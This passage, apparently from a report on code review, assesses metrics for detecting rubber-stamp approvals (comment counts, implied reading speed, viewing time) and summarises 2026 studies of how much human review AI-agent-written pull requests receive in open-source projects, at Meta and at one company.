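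The two averages are close, but individual projects differ greatly. On Gerrit, the share ranged from 4 percent at Qt to 60 percent at LibreOffice, and on GitHub from 13 percent at TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, to 60 percent at Django, a toolkit for building websites. The share was 8 percent in projects that a company manages or supports and 53 percent in community projects. Qt forbids authors to approve their own changes, while LibreOffice lets core developers approve theirs, so the metric may depend more on a project's rules than on its reviewers.

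The GitHub figure may also be too high. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that GitHub added its formal review feature only in September 2016, and that only four of 100 randomly chosen GitHub projects used it. In the others, a maintainer might discuss a change in ordinary comments and then merge it. Doğan and Tüzün's Django data start in 2012, so if their program looked only for formal reviews, it counted more than four years of Django's changes as unreviewed, however closely the maintainers had read them.

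Projects that review code by email have a similar problem. Developers of Xen, open-source software that lets one computer run several operating systems, send their changes to a mailing list, where others reply with comments and approvals. *Characterization of the Xen Project Code Review Process* (Izquierdo-Cortazar, Kurth and colleagues, 2016) matched these emails to merged commits by comparing subject lines, and found matches for 1,244 of the 2,204 commits for 2015. All changes to Xen are supposed to go through the list, so the matching probably missed reviews for many of the other 960 commits.

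Automatic approval makes the metric harder to interpret. Meta (2022) wrote that every change must be reviewed, "without exception". *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a newer system that can approve and merge some low-risk changes automatically. Some of these come from scripts that make the same predictable edit in many places, and Meta checks the script instead of each change. Meta would look negligent if those changes were counted as unreviewed, but counting them as reviewed would hide that nobody read them individually.

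The metric doesn't count any rubber-stamp approvals, because a second person did approve each change. Two colleagues who approve each other's work without reading it can reduce the metric to zero.

### Counting comments

The share of approvals without a comment is easy to calculate, but many of the reviews it flags may be careful, as Gön's study showed. The metric also misses any rubber-stamp approval that includes a comment, so a reviewer can avoid a flag by writing "nice work".

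Like defect density, comment density (the number of comments per thousand changed lines) makes small changes look better, even though it seems to correct for size. One remark on a ten-line change gives a density of 100, while ten thoughtful remarks on a 2,000-line change give 5.

A large number of comments can even be a sign of trouble. *Using Metrics to Track Code Review Performance* (Izquierdo-Cortazar, Sekitoleko and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2015, some members of Xen's advisory board saw a large rise in review messages and feared that long discussions were delaying changes. The 2016 study confirmed that delays had grown. In 2012, three quarters of the merged sets of changes went in within 15 days, but by 2014 that took about 30 days. The delay then returned to about its earlier level.

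The Xen Project then paid for a dashboard to measure what it called "real review contributions" instead of only counting approval tags. Xen reviewers can approve a change with either "Reviewed-by" or "Acked-by", but the prototype counted only the first. Lars Kurth, who was leading the work for Xen, objected that maintainers tend to use "Acked-by". At one point on the prototype's chart, he found 117 "Reviewed-by" tags and 150 "Acked-by" tags, so the count of reviews left out more than half of the approvals. In *Prototype Code Review Dashboards (input required)*, Kurth (2016) proposed counting as a reviewer anyone who had used either tag or commented on someone else's change.

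The exchange revealed other errors in the counts. If someone approved three versions of the same change, the prototype recorded three reviews. Its comment count probably included authors' replies to their reviewers, so an author who argued a lot would have looked like an active reviewer. Even correct counts would not have solved the main problem, because the tags "represent an outcome, but not really the effort", as Kurth wrote in another message that month.

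Comments are also weaker evidence that a reviewer read the code now that AI can write them. A reviewer can give a diff to a chatbot and post its remarks without reading either. The remarks may refer to particular lines and raise real problems, so the review would pass both comment metrics, and probably a stricter test of how specific the comments are. Ignoring comments from automated accounts would not help, because the reviewer posts the remarks from their own account. Even reviewers who read the code may rely heavily on a tool's text, as the experiment with ChatGPT Plus suggested.

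### Reading speed implied by the clock

McIntosh's team identified hasty reviews in Qt by their implied reading speed, which is the number of lines divided by the time from request to approval. That time includes waiting and other work, so the reviewer may have read faster than the implied speed, but not slower. Someone who approves 400 lines five minutes after the request, for example, must have read them at 4,800 lines an hour or faster. The metric can therefore identify fast reviews, but a low implied speed doesn't show that the reviewer read slowly.

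The metric therefore misses most quick readings. According to Doğan and Tüzün, the median change at Google has 24 changed lines. At a threshold of 500 lines an hour, the metric would flag such a change only if the reviewer approved it in less than three minutes. If a request waits four hours before anyone opens it, the metric can flag only changes of more than 2,000 lines.

A team can remove some of the waiting from the calculation by stopping the clock at approval instead of at the merge, because accepted changes often sit idle. Kudrjavets and colleagues estimated that cutting the delay between approval and merge could speed up reviews on Phabricator, the platform that Meta uses, by 29 to 63 percent. Meta's measure, Time In Review, also leaves out the periods when the author is revising the change, but still includes the time before a reviewer opens it.

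A reviewer whose review is flagged may have had good reasons to be quick. They may have read a draft before the author formally asked for a review, in which case they may have spent longer reading than the elapsed time. Kudrjavets and colleagues also found that reviewers were more likely to accept a change immediately if it was small or if its author already had many accepted changes. Some of those approvals may be careless, but small changes also take less time to read.

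The result also depends on which lines the team counts. SmartBear's tool offers several totals, including the sum of added, changed and removed lines and the difference between added and removed lines. If an author removes 300 lines and adds 310, and the reviewer approves the change after half an hour, the implied speed is 1,220 lines an hour using the sum and 20 using the difference. According to SmartBear, hiding whitespace changes doesn't affect the totals, so a change that only re-indents a file can count as hundreds of lines.

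Reviewers can evade a metric that flags quick approvals by waiting before they approve. A reviewer who skims a change and approves it an hour later scores better than one who approves it immediately, and the author has to wait the extra hour.

### Approvals per day

A reviewer who approves 40 changes in a day probably didn't read them all closely, but a sensible daily limit on approvals depends on how large the changes are. Someone who reviews 200 lines an hour for two hours a day can cover 400 lines, which is eight changes of 50 lines or four of 100.

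A fixed limit can go out of date quickly. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that lines per change merged by a person rose 106 percent in a year. Changes per developer rose 51 percent, and the paper attributes more than 80 percent of that increase to coding agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer's output in lines roughly tripled. Because changes are longer, a limit of eight approvals a day would allow reviewers to pass about twice as many lines as a year earlier.

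A rise in approvals doesn't necessarily mean less careful reading. When Meta's tool began suggesting another change to review as soon as a reviewer finished one, review actions per day rose by 17 percent. Reviewers may have been skimming, or they may have spent less time looking for their next task. A daily count also wrongly flags people who save their reviews for one afternoon a week, and it misses someone who rubber-stamps one change a day. Reviewers could stay under a daily limit by holding some approvals until the next morning.

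### Late commits

Late commits matter for security, as described earlier, but they are weak evidence of how well the reviewer read the earlier version. A late commit might correct a spelling mistake that the reviewer pointed out when approving. A rubber-stamped change has no late commits if the author had finished it before asking for a review.

GitHub's setting that cancels an approval when the diff changes can reduce this metric to zero. Authors may still add code late, but they then need another approval, which the reviewer may give without reading the new code.

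Xen's dashboard looked for a related sign, comments made after an approval. Kurth thought these showed that something had gone wrong in the review. That might be true if the comment points out a bug the approver missed, but a late comment also shows that somebody was still reading the code. The prototype found no such comments in the previous year, which Kurth said was clearly wrong. A team should therefore check its data before treating a zero as a good result.

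### Concentration of reviewers

Under Doğan and Tüzün's rule, an author's "review buddy" is someone who reviewed at least half of the author's changes. Before applying the rule, they removed changes that nobody but the author had reviewed. They required at least 50 contributions so that a newcomer with three changes wouldn't acquire a buddy by chance, and most of the developers they surveyed thought this minimum was reasonable.

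The rule doesn't work for very small teams. In a team of three, each author has only two possible reviewers, so if a teammate reviews every change, one of them must have reviewed at least half of the author's changes. Every author with 50 contributions would therefore have a buddy, even if the team shared its reviews as evenly as possible.

In larger teams, expertise or the review tool may explain the concentration. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that recommends reviewers to authors. In one version, the most important factor was how long a candidate had spent looking at that author's changes in the past 90 days. Such a tool can keep sending an author's work to the same person even if the two aren't friends. Rigby's team later tested a version that favoured people with fewer reviews to do. Authors accepted these suggestions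 when the person had reasonable expertise, and otherwise looked further down the list for someone more experienced.

Poor records can hide how concentrated reviewing is. Kurth found that the prototype at Xen treated different spellings of a name as different people, so one busy reviewer would be counted as several less busy ones. An author could also avoid having a single regular approver by rotating among three friends who approve without reading.

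### Five reviews and three metrics

The table below applies three of the metrics to five invented pull requests. It flags a review that has no comments, fewer than 5 comments per thousand lines, or an implied speed above 500 lines an hour. The limit of 5 comments is arbitrary.

| | What the reviewer did | Changed lines | Time to approval | Comments | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
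| A | Read carefully for 45 minutes and found nothing wrong | 120 | 1 hour | 0 (flag) | 0 (flag) | 120 |
| B | Skimmed for 2 minutes and added three remarks as padding | 400 | 5 minutes | 3 | 7.5 | 4,800 (flag) |
| C | Glanced at it for 1 minute | 300 | 3 hours | 0 (flag) | 0 (flag) | 100 |
| D | Spent an hour on the 60 lines that a person had written; a tool had generated the rest | 2,000 | 90 minutes | 4 | 2 (flag) | 1,333 (flag) |
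| E | Glanced at it for 30 seconds and wrote "nice work" | 40 | 20 hours | 1 | 25 | 2 |

B, C and E are rubber stamps. The two comment metrics flag only C, and implied speed flags only B. None of the three metrics flags E, because one remark is a lot for such a small change and the reviewer took most of a day to respond.

Combining the metrics doesn't help much here. If the team requires at least two flags before calling a review superficial, it will accuse the reviewers of A, C and D, two of whom were careful. Two of the metrics use the same comments, so a lack of comments alone gives a review two flags.

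Viewing time would work better. Dividing the changed lines by the time each reviewer spent viewing them gives 160 lines an hour for A, 12,000 for B, 18,000 for C, 2,000 for D and 4,800 for E. A limit of 500 lines an hour would flag all three rubber stamps (B, C and E), with one false alarm for D, whose reviewer was right to skip the generated code.

### Time spent viewing a change

Meta started to use viewing time when it tried to speed up its reviews. In early 2021, half of its changes spent no more than a few hours waiting for reviewers, but the slowest quarter took up to a day longer. The longer an engineer's slowest reviews took, the less satisfied the engineer was. Meta worried that shortening these waits would encourage rubber-stamping, so it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, and expected this to fall if rubber-stamping increased.

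Rigby and colleagues used viewing time in the same way in randomized trials of new features at Meta. In a 2022 trial with 82,000 changes, a more accurate tool for recommending reviewers had no significant effect on viewing time. A 2023 trial with 12,500 authors covered changes sent to a whole team. The researchers suspected that these changes waited because each member left them to someone else, so the new system assigned each change to one of the three most suitable reviewers, chosen at random. Time in review fell by 11.6 percent, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers rushed.

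This is good evidence that a company can shorten the wait for a review without making reviewers read less. It doesn't show that the reviews were thorough to begin with, since an average can stay the same when most reviewers have always skimmed.

An average can also hide an increase in rubber-stamping. Suppose ten reviewers each spend ten minutes on a review. A year later, two of them approve without looking, but changes are larger and the other eight take 12.5 minutes each. The average is still ten minutes. To avoid this, a team can compare each viewing time with the size of the change. According to Rigby and colleagues, SmartBear's tool has tracked viewing time since 2006 to identify reviewers who looked at a change too briefly for its size.

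Viewing time may include periods when the page is open but the reviewer is away, and it may miss someone who downloads the code and reads it in another program. Reviewers who know about the measure can also inflate it by leaving a browser tab open. But viewing time excludes the hours before the reviewer opened the change, which are the largest source of error in implied reading speed.

### What happens when reviewers know the metric

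All these metrics measure something that usually accompanies careful reading, such as comments or time spent. They become less accurate when reviewers are judged by them, because it is easier to write a comment or leave a page open than to read 300 lines. The metrics can then improve while the reviews stay the same or get worse.

One aim of Xen's dashboard was to "reward" people for reviewing, and possible measures included each person's number of comments and approval tags. Rewarding these counts could encourage trivial comments and rubber-stamp approvals. A more balanced measure in Xen Project's *Code Review Dashboard* compares each person's review activity with the number of changes they submit. It can identify people who rarely review others' work, but they could improve their score with a few quick approvals.

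Speed targets encourage superficial reviews. In Kudrjavets and Rastogi's survey of 75 engineers, respondents found the time from publishing a change to merging it the most useful measure, but a reviewer can improve that figure by approving everything immediately. Meta pairs a speed goal with a measure of viewing time, which is sensible because skimming to meet the goal would reduce viewing time.

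Viewing time is also safer for evaluating a new tool than for scoring individual reviewers. In Meta's trials, researchers compared large groups to decide whether to keep a feature, so a reviewer had little to gain from leaving a tab open. If a manager used the same data in performance reviews, every reviewer would have a reason to leave tabs open.

### Checking a metric with a second reading

A team can test whether a metric works by having people review a random sample of changes again. For example, to test the limit of 500 lines an hour on implied reading speed, it could pick 100 flagged and 100 unflagged approvals at random from past months and mix them together. The second reviewers shouldn't know which approvals were flagged or see the original comments. They should read the version that the first reviewer saw, because the merged code no longer contains the problems that the review fixed.

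The team then counts the problems the second readers find in each group and checks how many of them the first reviewers had raised. For example, the second readers might find 50 problems in each group, of which the first reviewers had raised 20 in the unflagged group and 5 in the flagged group, or 40 and 10 percent. With samples this small, the true shares could be anywhere from about 28 to 54 percent for unflagged reviews and 4 to 21 percent for flagged ones, but the flagged reviews would still be clearly worse. If both shares were about 30 percent, the team should stop using the metric.

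Comparing the share of bugs that reviewers missed is better than comparing the number, because the number would also rise if the flagged changes had more bugs. The share could still be misleading if bugs in the flagged changes were harder to find, so the team should compare changes of similar size and type.

This method doesn't work for approvals without comments, because those reviewers' share would be zero however carefully they read. For these approvals, the team can count how many of the changes had a problem worth fixing. If the second readers find one in only 5 of 100 changes, most of the reviewers had little to report. If they find one in 40 of the 100, the approvals deserve a closer look, though the experiments with planted defects showed that attentive reviewers also miss many defects.

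At 200 lines an hour, a second reading of 200 changes of 100 lines each would take 100 hours. A team could start with a smaller sample, which would be enough to identify a metric that is wrong most of the time.

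## What repository records show about review of agent-written code

Coding agents can write changes faster than people can read them, which gives reviewers a reason to approve without looking closely. Several 2026 studies looked for signs of this in repository records. In one sample of popular open-source projects, 84 percent of agent-written pull requests had no recorded human review. But in the projects that allowed a comparison, people reviewed agent-written and human-written changes almost equally often. At one software company, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89 to 68 percent as agents took over most of the coding.

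### Agents reviewing agents

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests.

| Who reviewed the change | Pull requests | Share |
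|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Only agents | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| Agents and people | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| Only people | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People therefore left a trace on 5,350 of the pull requests, or 15.9 percent. Of the 12,975 pull requests with any review, 58.8 percent had only agents as reviewers, 10.1 percent had only people and 31.1 percent had both. (The paper's text gives 40.34 percent for reviews with both, but its own counts give 31.1.)

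Someone may have looked at some of the changes in the 61.4 percent. Duma's team counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no review comments, even if someone had approved it, because they couldn't distinguish silent approvals from changes that nobody read. The developer who used the agent may also have read the code in an editor before opening the pull request, and GitHub has no record of that. The researchers don't report how many of these pull requests the projects merged, so the figure may also include some that maintainers ignored and later closed, which aren't rubber-stamp approvals.

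Some of the projects also had human-authored pull requests in AIDev, so Duma's team could compare the two within the same projects.

| Who reviewed the change | Agent-authored (9,616) | Human-authored (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only agents | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Agents and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| At least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

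In these projects, people took part in reviews of agent-written and human-written code about equally often, and agent-authored changes were slightly more likely to get at least some review. The high figure for the full sample comes mostly from the other projects, where 17,840 of 23,980 agent-authored pull requests (74 percent) had no recorded review. Duma's team don't explain what was different about those projects, but many may have had only one active developer and no one else to review the code.

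The clearest difference is that people were seldom the only reviewers of agent-written code. When a person took part in the review, an agent had also reviewed the change in 81 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent for human-written code. Duma's team didn't account for the size or complexity of the changes, so part of this difference may come from the kind of work people give agents.

A review by both a person and an AI agent may involve little human examination. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects that had adopted AI reviewers, regardless of who wrote the code. In 75 to 95 percent of the reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. One person replied, "I cannot reproduce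 the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the change.

Zhong and colleagues also found more bad practices in reviews involving AI than in reviews by people alone. This result is weaker evidence of careless reviewing than it seems, because it came mainly from "review buddies", defined as reviewers who review at least half of an author's changes. Zhong's team applied the label to AI reviewers too, so a tool that automatically reviews every change meets the definition for every author, however carefully people read.

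### Comments that tell an agent what to do

A person can comment on an agent's pull request without evaluating it, for example by telling the agent to run the tests again. Duma's team wrote a program that sorted human comments by wording, classing a comment as steering if it named an agent and gave a command such as "fix", "update" or "rebase".

In the full sample, 3,154 of the 11,118 human comments on agent-authored pull requests (28.4 percent) were steering, or instructions to an agent. In projects with both agent and human authors, steering made up 25.9 percent of human comments on agent-authored pull requests and 1.6 percent on human-authored ones. A team that measures oversight by counting human comments will therefore count many instructions to agents as reviews.

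But an instruction can also come from a careful review. Suppose an agent had written the shop's free-delivery change, and a reviewer noticed the false sentence on the basket page. The reviewer might write "@copilot update the basket page, which still says 'more than £50'", addressing GitHub's coding agent, Copilot. The program would class this comment as steering, although the reviewer has found a problem that a review should find. It would class "LGTM" and "thanks" as human review. Duma's team had first tried to separate such remarks from real feedback, but the people labelling the comments disagreed too often.

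The researchers checked 800 comments by hand and found that the program had categorized 96.5 percent of them correctly. The program is therefore reliable at categorizing comments, but a comment's category doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code.

### When the person who prompted the agent is the only reviewer

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) mostly analyses what developers write about code review, but it begins with records of which people took part in each review at 2,860 open-source projects. Each project had at least ten stars and pull requests from both agents and people. The researchers calculated shares for each project and then averaged them, so that a few huge projects wouldn't dominate the results.

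| People in the discussion of a merged pull request | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agarwal and colleagues treat the developer who prompted the agent as the author of an agent-authored change. A review is author-only if the author is the only person in the discussion, even if bots also comment. Author-only review was almost twice as common for agent-authored changes as for human-authored ones. The difference held in a comparison within 1,553 projects, so it isn't merely due to agents working in projects with different habits.

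Whether agent-written code gets less independent review than human-written code depends on who counts as the author. If the developer counts as the author and the agent as a tool, 25.4 percent of agent-written pull requests had an independent participant, compared with 48.0 percent of human-written ones. If the agent counts as the author, the developer is an independent reviewer, and the share for agent-written pull requests rises to 65.5 percent. Agarwal's team consider both readings defensible.

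Which reading is better depends on what the review is for. A rule that no one person can change the software unnoticed requires a second person, and an agent acting on the developer's instructions doesn't count as one. Author-only review also doesn't spread knowledge of the code to a colleague. For finding defects, the developer is between an author and an outsider. They didn't write the code, so they may notice a wrong comparison that its author would miss. But if they forgot about the basket page when they wrote the prompt, they will probably forget it again when they read the diff.

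Even the term "author-only review" may overstate how much review took place. It requires only that the developer took part in the discussion, and people's comments on agent-authored changes are often commands, so some of these reviews may consist of one instruction to the agent.

### Why studies disagree about the number of comments

Agarwal's team found that 50.2 percent of agent-authored pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9 percent of human-authored ones. Agent-authored pull requests were also less likely to have more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines (27.8 percent, compared with 34.5 percent).

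Other studies from the same year found more discussion of agent-written code. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent-authored pull requests with the same number of human-authored ones from Python projects. The agent-authored ones averaged 2.24 comments and the human-authored ones 1.54. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), that result comes from 278,790 review conversations.

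These findings can all be true, because they measure different things. Suppose 50 of 100 agent-authored pull requests have no comments and the other 50 have five each, while 38 of 100 human-authored ones have none and the other 62 have three each. The agent-authored group has more pull requests without comments, but it also has a higher average, at 2.5 comments compared with 1.9. The Python data show signs of this pattern. The median was one comment for both groups, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues attribute the higher average to a few agent-authored pull requests with very long discussions, one of which had 90 comments. Another difference is that a count of rounds in review conversations leaves out changes that nobody discussed.

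Bot comments explain another part of the conflict. The Python study counts agents as discussion contributors, so its comment totals probably include agents' comments. Dividing the comments Duma's team counted by the number of pull requests in the same-project comparison shows how much this matters.

| Comments per pull request | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| From people and agents | 2.40 | 1.79 |
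| From people | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| From people, without commands to agents and other tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Agent-authored pull requests had 34 percent more comments in total but 17 percent fewer from people. Excluding commands, they had 42 percent fewer comments from people. Some commands contain real feedback, but even if all of them did, people would still have left fewer comments on agent-authored pull requests. Including or excluding bot comments can therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same records.

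The result also depends on which agents are in the sample. Mazloomzadeh's team compared five agents with humans by the number of comments on their pull requests, using Cliff's delta. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen agent pull request has more comments than a human one, minus the chance that it has fewer. The table also gives the share of each agent's closed pull requests that the projects merged, calculated from the study's counts.

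| Agent | Cliff's delta for comments | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | 0.37 | 38% |
| Copilot | 0.28 | 69% |
| Cursor | 0.24 | 54% |
| Claude Code | 0.05 (not significant) | 76% |
| Codex | −0.15 | 90% |

Pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than those from people, though the difference was significant for only three. Pull requests from Codex, OpenAI's agent, drew fewer. Codex also wrote 64 percent of the agent-authored pull requests in the study's projects, so a sample with more of its work will tend to show less discussion. The agents whose pull requests were most often rejected drew the most comments, even though the comment comparison covers only merged changes. This might mean reviewers comment more on code with more problems, but five agents are too few to establish a pattern, and developers may give different agents different tasks.

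Task type affects how much there is to discuss. In the Python projects, developers used agents mostly for repetitive, well-defined work such as documentation, tests and updates to dependencies (the outside software that a program relies on). Among projects that merged some changes without review, Agarwal's team found that 69 percent of agents' test changes had no human review, compared with 41 percent of their changes to code structure and 25 percent of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rates varied only from 8 to 14 percent. The projects seem to have reviewed agents' work according to the risk they saw in it. That can be a sensible use of reviewers' time, but a test that checks the wrong thing can hide a bug for years.

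Easy tasks may also explain an odd result in *On Autopilot?* (2026). When people worked with AI, contributors who owned little of a project's code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although one would expect a team to check code from less familiar contributors more carefully. Merged pull requests from the less experienced half of these contributors, measured by share of ownership, took an average of 0.62 days to close, compared with 1.03 days for the upper half. The paper suggests that these contributors were picking simple jobs, but it didn't test this, so less careful review is still a possible explanation.

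### Faster merges, but a disputed comparison

Most of the evidence on merge times suggests that agent-written code is accepted faster. In Agarwal's data, the median agent-authored pull request merged sooner than the median human-authored one in every month. In the Python projects, changes by each of the five agents merged faster on average, though the difference was clear only for Copilot and Codex.

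Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*: agent-authored pull requests received slightly more discussion than human-authored ones and had a longer median time to merge. They suggest that reviewers may be inspecting AI-generated code more cautiously. They used AIDev, as the Python study did, so the dataset alone can't explain the disagreement, but they selected different pull requests from it. They give no figures for either comparison, so their result deserves less weight than the two that come with measurements.

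The speed of a merge doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code. A person who prompted an agent and watched it write every line may merge the work within minutes. Comments from bots would also raise the discussion count, even if people were no more careful.

### Changes between 2025 and 2026

Projects seem to have become less willing to merge agent-written code without human involvement. In Agarwal's sample, more than half of the merged agent-authored pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12 percent, slightly below the steady rate of about 14 percent for human-authored ones. (The 34.5 percent in the earlier table is higher because it covers the whole period and gives every project equal weight.) Over the same months, the median time to merge an agent-authored change rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours. For human-authored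 changes, it rose from about five hours to eight.

Most of this improvement came from changes with at least one person in the discussion. Often the only person was the developer who had prompted the agent, and independent review grew much less.

Agarwal's team contrast their result with a study by Yu and colleagues (2026), who found that individual reviewers approved more agent-written code and commented on less of it over time. The two trends are compatible, because a project can start requiring someone to review every agent-authored change while its reviewers become more trusting. The rising share of reviewed changes would then hide a decline in how thorough the reviews are.

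*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects for AI research and development. It counts a change as reviewed only if a person other than the change's author submitted a formal review. Throughout the period studied, about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use met this standard, and the rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

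That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it seems to come from a few prolific people whose many AI-written changes get little review, rather than from a general tendency to neglect AI-written code. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30 percent. These contributors therefore already had less review than others before they used agents.

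The number of human comments per thousand lines also fell, both for pull requests with signs of AI and for those without. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* treats this as a possible sign that reviewers are paying less attention. However, this rate also falls when changes get longer. The group without signs of AI may include AI-written code that left no trace, which would make the two groups look more alike.

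### Longer queues at Meta

Companies can require reviews and see more of their own records than outsiders can see on GitHub. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that changes at the company have roughly doubled in length within a year and that the share reviewed within 24 hours is falling, though it doesn't say by how much. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

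Meta's growing review queue suggests that many reviewers still spend time on each change, or at least don't approve it immediately. If they rubber-stamped everything, they would have little trouble keeping up. But the queue also puts pressure on them to go faster, since more people are waiting for reviews.

Meta has responded by removing people from some reviews. Its automatic approval system, RADAR, had merged more than 331,000 low-risk changes by the time of the paper. Developers reverted (undid) these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents (failures in the live service) at one fiftieth the rate. But RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so they should have fewer problems whoever reviews them. To find out what human review would have added, Meta would need to send people a random sample of the changes RADAR accepts.

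### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, analysing 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. By April 2026, it was labelling about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

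Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. More developers were also contributing, so the company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at around half. Among pull requests that a human reviewed, the share with no written comment therefore rose from about 56 to roughly 70 percent.

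The number of reviews rose, although these percentages make it look as though reviewers cut back. The table below scales the company's pull requests to 100 in early 2025. The figures are approximate and assume that the shares and the growth in volume describe the same months.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
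| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on more changes than before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. The records fit two explanations. Reviewers may have had time for only a few thorough reviews and approved the rest without one. Or an AI reviewer may have already raised the obvious problems, and the author may have fixed them before a person looked at the change.

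The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines. This makes the lack of comments more worrying, since a reviewer is more likely to have something to say about a long change than a short one.

The study can't show that AI caused the decline in human review. The researchers could estimate the effect of AI on output because developers started using it at different times, but for review they had only one company-wide trend. That trend covers all pull requests, so it doesn't show whether reviewers skipped AI-authored changes more often than others. Human review may have declined because the company changed its review rules or decided its AI reviewer was good enough for some changes. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may see a smaller shift.

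### Merges and reverts at the same company

The company's merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. One might expect the rate to rise if reviewers had begun to approve everything, but abandoned pull requests lower it, and agents make it easy to start changes that nobody finishes.

Reverts are a better sign of harm because they happen after the merge. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, despite the drop in human review. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature, within either 7 or 14 days. Similarly, in the Python study, merged agent-authored changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as human-authored ones, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant.

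This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is too coarse to show that the missing reviews did no harm. Many bugs take longer than two weeks to surface, and a colleague may fix them instead of the author. A false sentence on a basket page might stay there for months without causing a revert. Customers notice the number of failures, which can grow even when the percentage of changes that fail is stable. As each developer's output of pull requests rose about 1.8-fold, their reverts rose 1.4-fold.

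## Experiments and surveys on reviewing AI-written code

Repository records show whether a reviewer commented on agent-written code, but not how the reviewer read it. In an eye-tracking experiment, developers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written, though the researchers didn't measure whether the developers found more faults. Developers in surveys say they trust AI-written code less and want stronger evidence before approving it. Yet in one survey, half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand.

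### Eye tracking and a false label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers review code differently when they believe AI wrote it. They used only code that people had written and falsely labelled parts of it as the work of an AI tool, so that real differences between AI and human code would not affect the results.

The 32 participants worked for 20 organizations in Europe and had an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes for each. The files averaged 77 lines and came from versions of two popular open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers planted faults in the files, such as a wrong variable or function call, along with signs of poor design.

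For each participant, two of the files had one or two labelled segments. Each label named a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The editor also highlighted the labelled segments. The researchers rotated the labels, so each of the seven segments had a label for 16 participants and no label for the other 16.

An eye tracker recorded fixations, which are pauses of more than 200 milliseconds on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. The total duration of a reviewer's fixations on a segment is the time they spent looking at it. Short saccades suggest detailed reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

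Participants spent longer on labelled code, with an estimated increase in fixation time of roughly 39 percent (95 percent interval: 9 to 75 percent). Fixation time rose from about 15 to 20 seconds for a six-line segment with nested conditions, and from about 25 to 40 seconds for the longest segment, which had 25 lines. The label made little difference for very short or simple segments. The eyes' jumps between fixations were about the same length with and without the label.

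Each of the 32 participants reviewed both labelled and unlabelled code, so differences between fast and slow readers largely cancel out. That is enough to show that the label increased viewing time, but not how large the increase is or which developers it affects most. The finding that complex code drew the most extra time comes from seven segments, none longer than 25 lines. Khojah and colleagues worry about what this means for the much larger changes that agents write, but reviewers might give up on a thousand labelled lines instead of slowing down.

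The experiment produced no result on how many faults participants found. Khojah's team planted the faults to make the reviews realistic, and told participants that nobody would assess their performance. Participants may have found more faults in the extra seconds, or they may have spent them rereading code they already understood.

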